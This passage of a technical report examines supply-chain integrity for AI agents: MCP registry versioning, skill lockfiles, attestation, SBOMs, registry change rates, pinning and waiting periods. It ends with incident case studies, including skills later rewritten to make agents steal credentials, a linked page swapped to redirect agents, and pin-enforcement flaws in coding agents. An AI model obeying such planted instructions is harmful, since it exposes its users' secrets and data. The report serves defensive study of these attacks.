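The MCP Registry, MCP's public catalogue of servers, stores each server's entry in a format called `server.json`. In the 2025 versions of the format, an entry contains the server's name and version, along with packages to install, web addresses to connect to, or both. Each package has an exact version and may have a SHA-256 hash, which the client must check if present. The hash is required only for MCPB files, which bundle a local server into a single download. A remote server's entry gives the server's address but no hash of its code. The format also has no field for tool definitions, so an operator can rewrite the definition of a tool such as `send_email` without changing the registry entry.

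Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility*, lists two further rules for server versions. Publishers may not use ranges such as `^1.2.3`, and they may not change a server's behaviour under an existing name and version. The first rule is easy to check by reading the entry, but the second depends on the publisher's honesty and care. Version numbers can mislead even when the publisher is honest. Vaughan mentions a server that reported version 1.0.0 while its package file listed 0.6.25.

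A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, goes further than MCP on signatures. Each agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a JSON file with its name, address, version and capabilities. If the owner chooses to sign the card's canonical form, changing the description invalidates the signature. The signature doesn't cover the model, instructions or code that the remote agent runs.

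An open-source skill installer from the software company Vercel writes a `skills-lock.json` file. In early 2026, each entry recorded where a skill came from and a hash of all the files in its folder. The hash covers the scripts as well as `SKILL.md`, but not the PDF library that a script installs when it runs.

Users can also pin a local server in their client's settings, which usually contain the command that starts it. In *Pin your MCP server versions*, Chi recommends adding an exact version to the package name, or a SHA-256 hash if the server comes as a Docker image. Chi notes that most introductory guides omit the version. Vaughan's Docker example uses a version label, `2.1.0`. This is better than `latest`, but the publisher can still move the label to a different image, which isn't possible with a hash. An exact package version still leaves the server's dependencies unpinned.

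### Attestation of remote servers

None of these records lets a client check the code on somebody else's machine. Attestation is an attempt to do that with special hardware. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. The processor also hashes the program's initial code and data and signs the resulting hash, called a measurement. A client can verify the signature through the hardware maker and compare the measurement with the one it expected.

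If the accounting vendor ran its server this way, the bookkeeper's client could refuse to connect after an unexpected change in the code, provided it already knew the right measurement. The convincing way to get that measurement is to read the source, build it and obtain the same hash. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether people can rebuild such programs, notes that doing so takes time and more expertise than most end users have. The alternative is to trust a figure from the vendor or an auditor. Every legitimate release changes the measurement, so somebody has to repeat the work each time.

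The measurement covers only what the program contained when it started. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its main code from an outside address while running. Unless the measured program checks what it downloads, the operator of that address could replace the code without changing the measurement.

A working product applies attestation to MCP, though not yet to the tool server. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source gateway that can run in a trusted execution environment. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, which allows, blocks or edits each one according to a written policy. The attestation includes a hash of the policy, and the gateway issues signed records of the calls and decisions. An outside auditor can then confirm which rules applied without relying on the gateway's operator. By default, the gateway signs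 one statement per session, but a firm can configure it to sign one per call.

Siddique notes that attestation doesn't show that the policy was a good one, relies on the processor's maker and its low-level software, and assumes that the attacker doesn't have physical access to the machine. The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with a device costing less than $1,000. In July 2026, cMCP was a developer preview, and its evidence stopped at the gateway. For the bookkeeper, it could prove that the gateway let a `send_email` call through, but not what the accounting server then did with the message. The project listed extending attestation to the tool server as future work.

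### What clients and gateways do after a change

The standard doesn't specify what to do when a tool's definition changes, so products handle it differently. OpenAI's late-2025 guidelines for apps in ChatGPT's directory, which are built on MCP, locked the names, descriptions and argument formats of an app's tools once it was listed, and developers had to resubmit the app for review to change them. In the same year, Microsoft documented a narrower check in its code editor, Visual Studio Code. The editor asks users to confirm that they trust a server when they add it or change its configuration, but the operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool without touching that configuration.

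Companies can add a gateway that makes the comparison for all their agents. Hangar's design lets each organisation choose whether a hash mismatch leads to a log entry, a warning or a block. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* defines a "drift alert" for a tool whose schema differs from a stored baseline.

| Product | What it compares | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's app directory | Tool names, descriptions and argument formats | The developer submits the app for review again |
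| Visual Studio Code | The server's configuration on the user's machine | The user confirms trust again |
| Claude Code plugins | The plugin's version | Automatic update from most official marketplaces, but not from third-party ones by default |
| Enclawed | The tool's name against a permitted list | A warning in the open edition, a refusal in the strict one |
| MCP Hangar's design | Tool hashes that an administrator approved | A log entry, a warning or a block |
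| Microsoft's gateway | The tool's schema against a baseline | An alert |
| toolprint | Hashes of definitions in a lockfile | A failed check, then a code review |

Under ChatGPT's rule, the decision is made by a reviewer who sees many apps, which suits users who couldn't judge a schema themselves. In Hangar, it is made by an administrator, who knows the firm's data but has to look at every change. Claude Code's automatic updates deliver fixes quickly but would deliver a malicious release just as quickly. These descriptions all come from the companies and developers themselves, and some clients have failed to enforce a pin.

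None of these comparisons covers the code on a remote server. A firm that worries about changes there can run the server itself or wait until attestation extends to the tool server.

### Official guidance and the case for leaving checks to clients

Outside bodies ask for more than the standard does, though their advice doesn't bind the makers of clients. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, issued a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Its entry on supply chains recommends signing tool definitions and pinning prompts, tools and configurations by hash. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists missing integrity checks and supply-chain failures as separate classes of threat. Forkast, a news site, reports that the US National Security Agency and Department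 of Defense issued a joint information sheet in 2026 warning that adoption of MCP had outpaced its safeguards.

The July revision also shifted some work away from the protocol. SecurityWeek quotes the internet company Akamai as saying that the changes "fundamentally reshape where security responsibilities reside", leaving more decisions to server developers and platform operators. That comment is about the revision as a whole, and clients were already responsible for noticing changed definitions before it.

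The maintainers explain their general approach most fully when discussing annotations, optional labels that describe a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. A March post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recounts that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The maintainers therefore made every annotation a hint, told clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and left the weight given to them up to each client. They argued that if a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee belongs in the authorization system, the connection or the environment where the tool runs.

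They also pointed out that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to confine the agent, while large companies want more information about each tool than the protocol offers. A mandatory prompt after every change would suit the companies better than the developers, whose agents may run overnight with nobody there to answer.

This reasoning is weaker for changed definitions than for annotations. A client cannot verify that a tool is read-only from its label, but it can compare a definition with its own stored copy without trusting the server. The standard could require that comparison and still let each client choose whether to log the change, prompt the user or block the tool, much as Hangar does. It is harder to decide which changes deserve attention, since a corrected typo and an instruction to attach bank statements both produce a new hash. The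 security group's charter leaves open whether a change after approval is a matter of versioning, a reason for fresh approval or a security event.

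## Measurements of public registries

A firm needs a component's name, version and source to pin it or list it in an SBOM. In 2026, several research teams measured how often public skills and MCP servers supply that information, and how often it changes.

### The dependencies of 1.43 million skills

Jia and colleagues made the largest of these counts. In June 2026 they downloaded 1,434,046 skills through SkillsMP, a site that indexes public skill files on GitHub. They built an analyser that looks for dependencies in each skill's header, prose and scripts.

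The analyser would first take the name, description and any version number from the header of the bookkeeper's PDF skill. It would then search for signs of dependencies, such as a `requires` field, an install command, a link to another skill or a mention of an MCP server. An install command such as `pip install pypdf` counts as a dependency straight away. A sentence that only mentions pypdf is weaker evidence, so the analyser looks up the name in the package registry. It accepts the package if the name matches exactly and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. Otherwise it keeps the mention as a note, so that example code and troubleshooting tips stay out of the results.

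The analyser then repeats the process for every other skill it has found, and traces each package's own dependencies. It records outside services but cannot inspect their internals. The result is a SkillBOM, an SBOM adapted to skills.

To test the analyser, two researchers separately listed the dependencies in 500 skill documents. They agreed on nearly all of the roughly 1,590 entries and settled the rest by discussion. Judged against their list, 92% of the dependencies the analyser reported were real (precision), and it found 98% of the real ones (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.95, both here and on 100 skills whose dependencies ran several layers deep. However, the team chose the 500 documents to cover every kind of dependency, and these documents contain about three dependencies each. The analyser found none in nearly two thirds of the full collection, so false alarms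 may make up a larger share of its results there.

Almost every skill has a name and a description, which the agent needs to decide when to load it. Only 20.12% include a version, and only 1.40% have a header field that could declare dependencies, although the analyser found dependencies in 36.60%. Names are poor identifiers because 58.73% of skills share theirs with at least one other skill, and skills with the same name nearly always differ in content. A pin therefore needs the repository, the path and a hash as well as the name.

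Outside services are the most common kind of dependency. The analyser found that 22.25% of skills depend on one, such as an MCP server or a web service, while 15.48% depend directly on a package and 8.92% on another skill. A lockfile could pin the packages and the other skills, but it could record little more than an address for a service.

Skills also inherit packages from the skills they reuse. For example, `windows-95-web-designer` lists three other skills and no packages, but it depends on 1,754 packages through those skills. Jia and colleagues counted every case in which a skill depends on a package, directly or indirectly. The dependency came through another skill in 71.87% of cases on npm and 73.33% on PyPI. Skills with very long dependency lists account for many of these cases, and the typical skill inherits few packages or none. However, 22.42% of skills with dependencies get packages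 only by reusing other skills, so a reviewer who reads only the skill's own `SKILL.md` would not see those packages.

Some skills also refer to each other in loops. One suite on Bitcoin wallets has 140 skills that cite one another, so approving one means approving the group. Jia and colleagues recommend that skills declare packages, services and other skills in separate fields, and that developers keep a lockfile-like record of versions and sources. They also suggest an audit command that checks the whole dependency graph.

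### What an SBOM can record about an agent

The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe more than packages. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with fields for training data and test results. It also has entries for services, which can give the provider, the addresses and whether callers must authenticate. SPDX 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields for a model's type, training and known limitations. For a hosted model or a remote server, these fields contain only the operator's own description.

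According to Jia and colleagues, existing SBOMs don't treat a skill as a separate component. SkillBOM gives each skill an identifier, records which services the skill uses, and can exchange data with both formats. Bhardwaj also generates an inventory of skills in CycloneDX format.

Finding the components is harder than recording them. Jia and colleagues ran five ordinary SBOM generators on the same 500 documents. The generators found between 39% and 66% of the packages and none of the skills or services, which amounts to 11% to 18% of all dependencies. These tools are designed for package manifests and lockfiles, but a firm that ran one on its agent's skills folder would get a similarly short list. When the team asked a language model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, to extract the dependencies directly, it found 55% of them, and about half of what it listed was wrong.

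*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, but the filename is not standardized. This makes the servers hard to inventory, because an SBOM generator can look for `package.json` in any JavaScript project but has no single filename to look for when listing an agent's MCP servers.

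Another approach is to make the inventory while the software runs. CISA and BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, distinguish six types of SBOM by when and how they are made. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) summarises the runtime type as capturing the components that execute, calls to outside services and anything the program loads dynamically. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) points out that an SBOM made at build time leaves out such runtime dependencies.

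*Bomfather* (2025) describes a recorder that runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and computes fingerprints from what it observes there. It could detect the agent's PDF library loading even though no manifest listed it. Another tool, which *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) attributes to Kawaguchi and colleagues, imitates a project's runtime behaviour in an isolated container and compares what it observes with what the project declares. This suits a program that does much the same thing on every run, but an agent may load different components in a trial than when processing real invoices.

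A kernel recorder also can't easily identify which web page or tool definition reached the model. The agent's client has that information, and Majeed and colleagues found that 90.8% of the applications log at least part of tool execution. The table compares three inventories of the bookkeeper's task, assuming the client logs everything it loads.

| Component | Generator that reads package files | SkillBOM made before the run | Inventory made during the run |
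|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Absent | Absent, unless a skill calls it as a service | The name the provider gave |
| Remote accounting server | Absent | A service, if a skill mentions it | Its address and the definitions it sent |
| PDF skill | Absent | Name, repository and path | The files the agent read, with hashes |
| PDF library | Present if a manifest names it | Present if the skill's text or scripts name it | The version installed, with its hash |
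| Exchange-rate page | Absent | Absent | Its address and a hash of the text |

The last column is the fullest, and it would let the firm find which of last month's jobs had used a bad release of the PDF library. *SBOM.EXE* (2024) went further and used a runtime inventory to block code. It lists the checksums of every class, or unit of code, that a Java program may load, and blocks the rest. Programs that generate code as they run caused trouble, because the generated bytes can differ each time. If an agent is supposed to find new components, such a list would constantly block them.

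### Servers launched without a fixed version

The MCP Registry lists exact versions, but users don't have to use them. A user's own settings may start a server with a command such as `npx -y @scope/server`, without specifying a version, so npm selects the release.

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, looked for such commands in public GitHub repositories that contain settings for coding agents. Of the 1,063 repositories that configure MCP servers and combine at least two kinds of agent component, 260 (24.5%) launch at least one server package without a fixed version. The rest do not necessarily pin their packages, since some may use only remote servers or code from their own project. The team found some of the repositories through curated lists and marketplaces, which favours projects that advertise their agent tooling.

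An unpinned command can run a stored copy instead of fetching the latest release. Kapner and colleagues note that npm can reuse a package already on the machine, and that Docker by default reuses an image it has already downloaded. The same release might run for months on the bookkeeper's laptop. An agent that starts each job on a fresh temporary machine has no stored copy, so it is more likely to get the latest release.

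Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) gathered a larger collection for *MCP-Eco*, with 9,200 server declarations from public repositories, including their commands and arguments. This collection could give a better estimate of the share with fixed versions, which they suggest as a question for other researchers. They could match only 5,975 of the declarations to a known server project, and they have not yet checked how accurate the matches are. For the remaining 35%, somebody compiling an inventory would have the name in the settings file but no confirmed source.

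*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and flagged 2.96% of them for having dependencies with no version constraint. The scan would not have flagged a range such as `^1.4.0`, so this low figure may understate how many servers have unpinned dependencies.

Majeed and colleagues found that only 37.2% of the applications they studied require a person's approval before running a tool, so a new version of a tool can often run without anyone approving it.

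### How often servers and tools change

Tools appear to change often enough that maintaining pins takes considerable work. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The most common change was a new tool description. A firm that had pinned the original definitions would have had to review or replace more than half of them, over a period that varied by server.

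The same team tested remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. When a server stops working, an agent may look for a substitute, which nobody will have pinned.

Tool changes affect reliability as well as security. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite tools in ways that imitated the real change histories, then gave agents the same tasks with the old and new versions. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% with the new versions, even though the changes were not intended as attacks.

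Kraishan compared every published version of the 21,643 servers in the official registry. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the study covers only each server's short description, packages and remote addresses. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% (about 21% of the whole registry) changed at least one of these. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these servers had an edited description, but 370 had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but points out that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

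Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation would typically have been out of date the same day, but this is true only for users who install a server as soon as its author publishes it. Authors often tidy up a new entry, and a user who arrives two months later reviews the tidied version.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found a slower rate. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the server entries changed in some way, and 3.3% changed their description. An easy mistake would have tripled the first figure. On a typical day, about 1.465% of entries changed. If every change struck at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

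1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%.

The real share is a third of that because the same servers change repeatedly. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, and three quarters never changed.

Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and found that re-checking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, mainly because just 5% of servers had any earlier description change to rank. In addition, roughly half of the changes were on servers too new to have a history. Bharti recommends comparing hashes and checking again whenever one differs, with a periodic sweep of the whole registry.

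The registry's description of a server is a single line of at most 100 characters, so the 3.3% is weak evidence of how often `send_email` might change. To measure that, a client would have to request the tool list repeatedly and save the responses. Tounoussi and colleagues collected 284,845 tool records, some from live servers and some from a directory, and plan to preserve successive versions in later releases of their data.

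### Actual use and harm

A server listed in a settings file may never run, and Tounoussi and colleagues warn that their declarations measure only configuration. Download figures are also an imperfect measure of use. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) matched only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to downloads from npm or PyPI. Those downloads count installations, so an agent that calls a tool a thousand times may add only one download, and an agent that uses a stored copy adds none. The risk to a typical user could be lower than the registry figures suggest if a few well-maintained servers handle most calls, but it could also be higher because a flaw in one popular server affects everyone who relies on it.

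Counts of weaknesses also need checking by hand. Kraishan's scanner searched for eight kinds of weakness and flagged a serious one in 11.14% of the servers. Kraishan read a sample of 294 findings and judged 56% correct. For one serious type, in which outside text can run as a command, only 7 of 42 were correct. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimate to roughly 7.6% of servers, most of which are exposed to the network without a login. The scanner found no tool descriptions with openly hostile instructions, though it would miss disguised ones.

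Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding, so frequent changes might be a useful warning sign. But Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance could explain both the changes and the findings, in which case pinning such a server would preserve its flaws.

Jia and colleagues found that 3,413 skills depend on axios, a popular npm package that attackers once compromised, and that 98% of these reach it only through other skills. This shows how far a bad release could spread, but whether any of those skills installed one depends on the date, the version and whether an agent ran the install command. *Exposed by Design* (2026) argues that only tests of live servers, not code or registry data, can show whether servers enforce logins and whether their tools behave consistently.

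### When pinning direct dependencies raises exposure

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a policy of pinning every direct dependency to an exact version on npm. It found that the policy does little good and, in large projects, does some harm.

In one study, researchers took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub. For five dates between September 2022 and September 2023, they used npm to work out which packages each project would have installed, first with the project's own version ranges and then with every direct dependency pinned. They measured exposure by counting the version ranges left anywhere in the project's dependencies, because a malicious release can enter through any of them. On average, pinning reduced the count only from 432 to 428, because most dependencies are indirect and other developers control their versions.

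Pinning can also add open ranges, because npm may install several versions of the same package. Suppose the accounting vendor's program uses a PDF reader and a date library, and the PDF reader also uses the date library. The program accepts `^2.0.0` of the date library and the PDF reader accepts `^2.3.0`. Version 2.5.0 satisfies both, so npm installs one copy. If the PDF reader and this version of the date library have no other dependencies, the project has three open ranges: two in the program and one in the PDF reader.

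Now the vendor pins the PDF reader and pins the date library to 2.0.0. The PDF reader can't use 2.0.0, so npm installs 2.0.0 for the program and 2.5.0 for the PDF reader. If 2.0.0 depends on three small packages that later releases dropped, and accepts a range of versions for each, those ranges are now open too. The project then has four open ranges instead of three, and an attacker has three more packages to target.

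Such conflicts become more likely as a project grows. In the statistical model that He and colleagues fitted, the effect of pinning on the logarithm of the number of ranges is about

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*),

where *n* is the number of packages in the project. With 50 packages, this comes to roughly 17% fewer ranges. With 2,000, it comes to about 13% more. The effect changes sign at 498 packages, a size that 26% of the GitHub projects reached. Pinned projects also had more known vulnerabilities, 2.70 on average instead of 2.13, since nobody in the simulation ever updated a pin.

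The model treats every range as equally likely to admit an attack, and it counts openings rather than attacks. The finding that pinning can add openings also depends on npm. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so pinning there causes conflicts that developers have to resolve, but it shouldn't add openings. The threshold of 498 doesn't apply to skills either, because an agent loads skills as text and has no comparable program to merge their versions.

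The finding does apply to many local MCP servers, since an exact version in the launch command pins only the server's own package.

For applications, He and colleagues recommend a lockfile. In their sample, 44.21% of the GitHub projects shared one with their code. But npm ignores a package's lockfile when someone installs the package as a dependency, so they propose that npm let packages publish their lockfiles and pass the pinned versions on to users.

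One study simulated attacks on npm's 1,000 most influential packages while the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. This reduced the average spread of an attack by 30% under npm's current rules, and by 76% when the 100 packages could pass on their full lockfiles. Both figures are upper limits because they assume that the reviewers recognise every malicious release at once. A similar arrangement for skills would concentrate reviewing on the few that many others reuse, and each user would inherit the results of those reviews.

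### Waiting before accepting a new release

A firm can set its package manager to ignore any release less than, say, seven days old, in the hope that somebody else will discover a malicious one first. This waiting period doesn't require a list of components in advance, so it can help even with packages that no lockfile covers, such as a PDF library that a bookkeeper's agent installs halfway through a task. It also blocks packages that attackers have just registered under names that models tend to invent.

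npm has an option, `--before`, that chooses versions as if the date were earlier, and He and colleagues used it to reconstruct past installations. Setting it to a week ago gives a seven-day wait. Suppose an attacker publishes version 1.4.1 of the PDF library on 1 June and the registry removes it on 3 June. An agent without the rule that runs on 2 June installs the malicious release. With the rule, it installs 1.4.0, and by 8 June, when 1.4.1 would have become eligible, the release has gone.

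The table shows how many days a bad release would remain available to the agent under different rules. The second row uses xz 5.6.0, which had been out for 34 days when Freund reported the backdoor. The third uses the average time to removal of 209 days that He et al. cite from Ohm et al. (2020).

| Time until discovery or removal | No wait | 7-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 days | 0 days | 0 days |
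| 34 days | 34 days | 27 days | 4 days |
| 209 days | 209 days | 202 days | 179 days |

A seven-day wait can stop most malicious releases even when their average time to removal is much longer, because the average doesn't show how removal times are spread. For example, if nine of ten malicious releases last two days and the tenth lasts 2,072, the average is 209 days, but the wait stops nine of them. If all ten last 209 days, the average is the same and the wait stops none.

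Waiting also delays repairs. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in version 1.4.0, the agent will keep installing that version for a week after the fix comes out. A firm can let a person approve an urgent fix early, but that person then has to check that the fix is genuine. The rule also relies on others to find problems. Automated scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears, but a backdoor like the one in xz, which somebody noticed only by running it, could stay hidden longer if everyone waited.

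A package registry records when each release arrived, but a skill copied from a git repository has dates that its author can set. To wait before adopting a new version of the skill, the client would have to record when it first saw that version and count from then. The client can't wait before adopting a change to a remote server, because it has no older version to fall back on.

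## Incidents in which a reviewed component was changed

Registry data shows how often components change, but seldom why or with what effect. Case reports can show the causes and effects, though only for a few components at a time. They are poor evidence of how common such attacks are, because security firms choose what to investigate and tend to publish the striking results. Most of the victim counts also come from firms that sell defences, and outsiders have rarely confirmed them, though they have often confirmed that a flaw or a malicious package existed.

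In the table, a pin is correctly enforced if the client compares the component with it before every use and refuses any component that doesn't match.

| Case | Demonstration or attack | What changed after approval | Would a correctly enforced pin have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCPoison, a flaw in the code editor Cursor (2025) | Demonstration | The command behind an approved server name | Yes |
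| `postmark-mcp`, an npm package (2025) | Attack | The server's code, in a new version | Yes, for users who had pinned an earlier version |
| Cloned skills on a public registry (2026) | Attack | The skills' instructions | Yes, for users who had pinned the harmless copy |
| A security firm's test skill (2026) | Demonstration | A web page that the skill told agents to follow | Only if the pin also covered the page |
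| Skills with abandoned repository names (2026) | Demonstration | Who controls the source | Yes, if the pin was a hash |
| Plugin4Shell, a flaw in four coding agents (2026) | Demonstration | The code delivered for a pinned commit | Yes, but the agents did not enforce their pins |
| MemTensor's packages (2026) | Attack | New versions, published with stolen credentials | Yes, for users who had pinned a clean version |

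### Approval tied to a name

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. A project's folder can contain a settings file that lists MCP servers, each with a name and the command that starts it. In 2025, Cursor required the user to approve a server when it first appeared, then tied that approval to the server's name. Check Point, a security company, reported in August 2025 that anyone who could edit the file could replace the command after the user approved the server, and Cursor would run the new command without requiring approval again. Check Point called the flaw MCPoison.

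In a shared project, any colleague who can change the code, or anyone who steals a colleague's password, could replace a command that a developer has already approved. The developer might approve a harmless command in March and run a different one in June just by opening the project. Check Point demonstrated the flaw and named no victims.

Cursor had the full command both times, so it could have compared the two. Since version 1.3, released in late July 2025, it has asked for approval again after any change to a server's entry. A hash of the whole entry would also have detected the replacement.

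The fix covers only the text of the command. If the command doesn't pin the package's version, the package can change without triggering a prompt from Cursor.

### Later versions that turned hostile

The npm package `postmark-mcp` let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. A developer outside Postmark published it, using code copied from Postmark's public repository and a name that looked official. According to Koi Security, which reported the attack in September 2025, the first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled.

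Unlike the altered `bcc` default in the earlier `send_email` example, this extra recipient was in the server's code, so a client that pinned only definitions would not have detected it. A lockfile entry for version 1.0.15 would have kept the new code out.

Koi estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads led to actual use. It also assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied messages daily. Only the download figure is a measurement, and automated scanners and mirrors also download packages.

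The developer deleted the package from npm, but installed copies remained. Postmark said it had no involvement and told anyone who had installed the package to remove it. Someone who first installed `postmark-mcp` the day after the malicious release would have pinned the malicious version. A rule that accepted Postmark software only with Postmark's signature would have protected that user too, because it would have refused every version, including the harmless ones.

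Attackers used the same delay with skills in 2026. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August, describes a campaign that Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, found on skills.sh, Vercel's public skill registry. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. At first the copies did nothing malicious. After many people had installed them, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect passwords and access keys from the machine and send them out.

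One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity said that these were not unique users, and it couldn't say how many people had fallen victim. A single agent that sets up a fresh machine for every job could account for hundreds of installs. The total also doesn't show how many installs came before the malicious change.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified. The removals support Zenity's finding that the skills were dangerous, but they are not evidence for the install count. Users still have to delete their copies by hand, and a firm without an inventory of its skills may not know which machines to check.

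Vercel's installer can record a hash of each skill's folder. A client that refused to load any other version would have kept early users on the harmless copy. For people who installed a clone after the change, a hash of that clone could not show that they had the wrong skill. TechRadar also reports that Zenity found hundreds of reserved package names with nothing in them. Zenity believes attackers were keeping these for later use, and an empty package would pass almost any review.

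Other clones carry malware from the start, and pinning one of those only preserves the malware. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes such a campaign, TrojanPony, which the security firm AIR reported in November. Since July, an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills. Each included the genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater started, it loaded a malicious library from the same folder. The updater's signature did not cover that library.

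One of these skills was still listed on skills.sh with passes from three security audits. AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malicious files, but 413 were forks, which are GitHub users' copies of other people's repositories. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the malware. *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same figure, but it also comes from AIR.

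### Instructions on a linked page

In June 2026, AIR tested whether a skill could pass review and still bring in new instructions afterwards. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, offered to design web pages with Stitch, a real Google product. For setup, it instructed the agent to rely on an outside documentation page on a domain that AIR, not Google, controlled.

Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the skill passed scanners including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then replaced the page with instructions that made agents report only the user's email address.

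Hoppe (2026), an outside developer, checked part of this in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* by following the skill's traces on GitHub, including AIR's request to add it to a public collection and the review of that request. The file contained no malicious line. Its setup steps were the kind an honest author would write for a young product, except that the address was wrong. Hoppe thinks that anyone who didn't already know where Google hosts Stitch had no chance of noticing. That seems too strong for a reviewer, who could look up the address, but it is fair for a user who never opens the file.

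The file was still online on 23 September, and the collection still offered the skill, three months after AIR published results showing what was wrong with it.

The number of agents reached is less certain because the figure comes from AIR alone. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR's later report, *Plugin4Shell*, describes the same test as having "seized control of over 26,000 agents". That may fairly describe what the page could have told the agents to do, but the test itself collected email addresses.

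A hash of the skill's folder would have matched throughout, because the link stayed the same and only the page behind it changed. To detect the swap, the reviewer would also have had to record a hash of the page, and every client would have had to check that hash before reading the page.

Pinning the page would also have been awkward, because documentation for a new product changes often and each legitimate edit would have stopped the agent until somebody approved it. A rule limiting which sites an agent may install software from would have blocked this page without needing a hash.

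### Repositories that changed hands

A skill's listing usually points to a repository under a GitHub account name. If the owner renames the account, someone else can register the old name and create a repository at the old address. Anyone who follows the listing then receives the new owner's files. This can happen even if the people who wrote, listed and reviewed the skill all acted honestly.

AIR says that 925 skills already in use were open to this kind of takeover, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR describes the skills as "hijacked", but presents them as evidence of what an attacker could do, so the figures shouldn't be read as a count of victims.

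An academic study, *From Capability to Vulnerability* (2026), confirmed the weakness on a smaller scale. It collected 238,180 unique skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and found that adversaries could hijack existing ones. According to CraftedSignal's summary of the research (2026), 121 skills, or about one in 2,000, pointed to seven vulnerable repositories. An attacker who took over one repository would have gained about 17 skills on average. The most popular of the 121 had a little over 2,000 downloads.

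AIR's figure is nearly eight times higher. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different collections and marketplaces grew quickly during the year. But the academic result does not support the claim of 134,000 affected agents.

Identification failed because the listing recorded an account name, which can pass from one person to another. A pin that recorded only the name and the address would have led to the new owner's files, but a hash of the reviewed files would not have matched them. If the new owner had copied the original files exactly, the hash would have matched and the user would have received what the reviewer approved. A marketplace can repair an affected listing by pointing it to the author's new account name and adding the hash. Names of AI models can pass to new owners in the same way.

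Scanning the files on each download is a weaker safeguard than checking them against a hash. CraftedSignal reports that scanners disagreed widely on this collection, with the strictest failing 41.93% of the skills and the most lenient 3.79%. *From Capability to Vulnerability* found that scanners raise many false alarms when they examine a skill without the repository around it, so a firm that blocked every flagged skill would lose many useful ones.

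### A pin that four agents did not enforce

The usual defense against this kind of takeover is to pin the plugin to a commit. A commit is a saved state of a project in Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code, and Git identifies each one by a 40-character hash. A marketplace can list a plugin with the commit that somebody reviewed, and the agent should then install that commit even if someone else later takes control of the repository.

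On 17 September 2026, AIR reported that four widely used coding agents did not enforce these pins. They were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agent asked git for the pinned commit but never checked that the code it installed came from that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request produce different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned commit. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell.

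The marketplace had worked correctly, since a reviewer had read the right code and the listing contained the right hash. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Gemini CLI failed slightly differently from the others. It downloaded the correct commit, but a later step could put different code on the disk.

The missing check is short. After fetching the plugin, the agent asks git which commit is actually in the folder and stops if the hash differs from the pin. Constantin describes this as a one-line repair. The vendors responded differently:

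| Agent | Vendor's position |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
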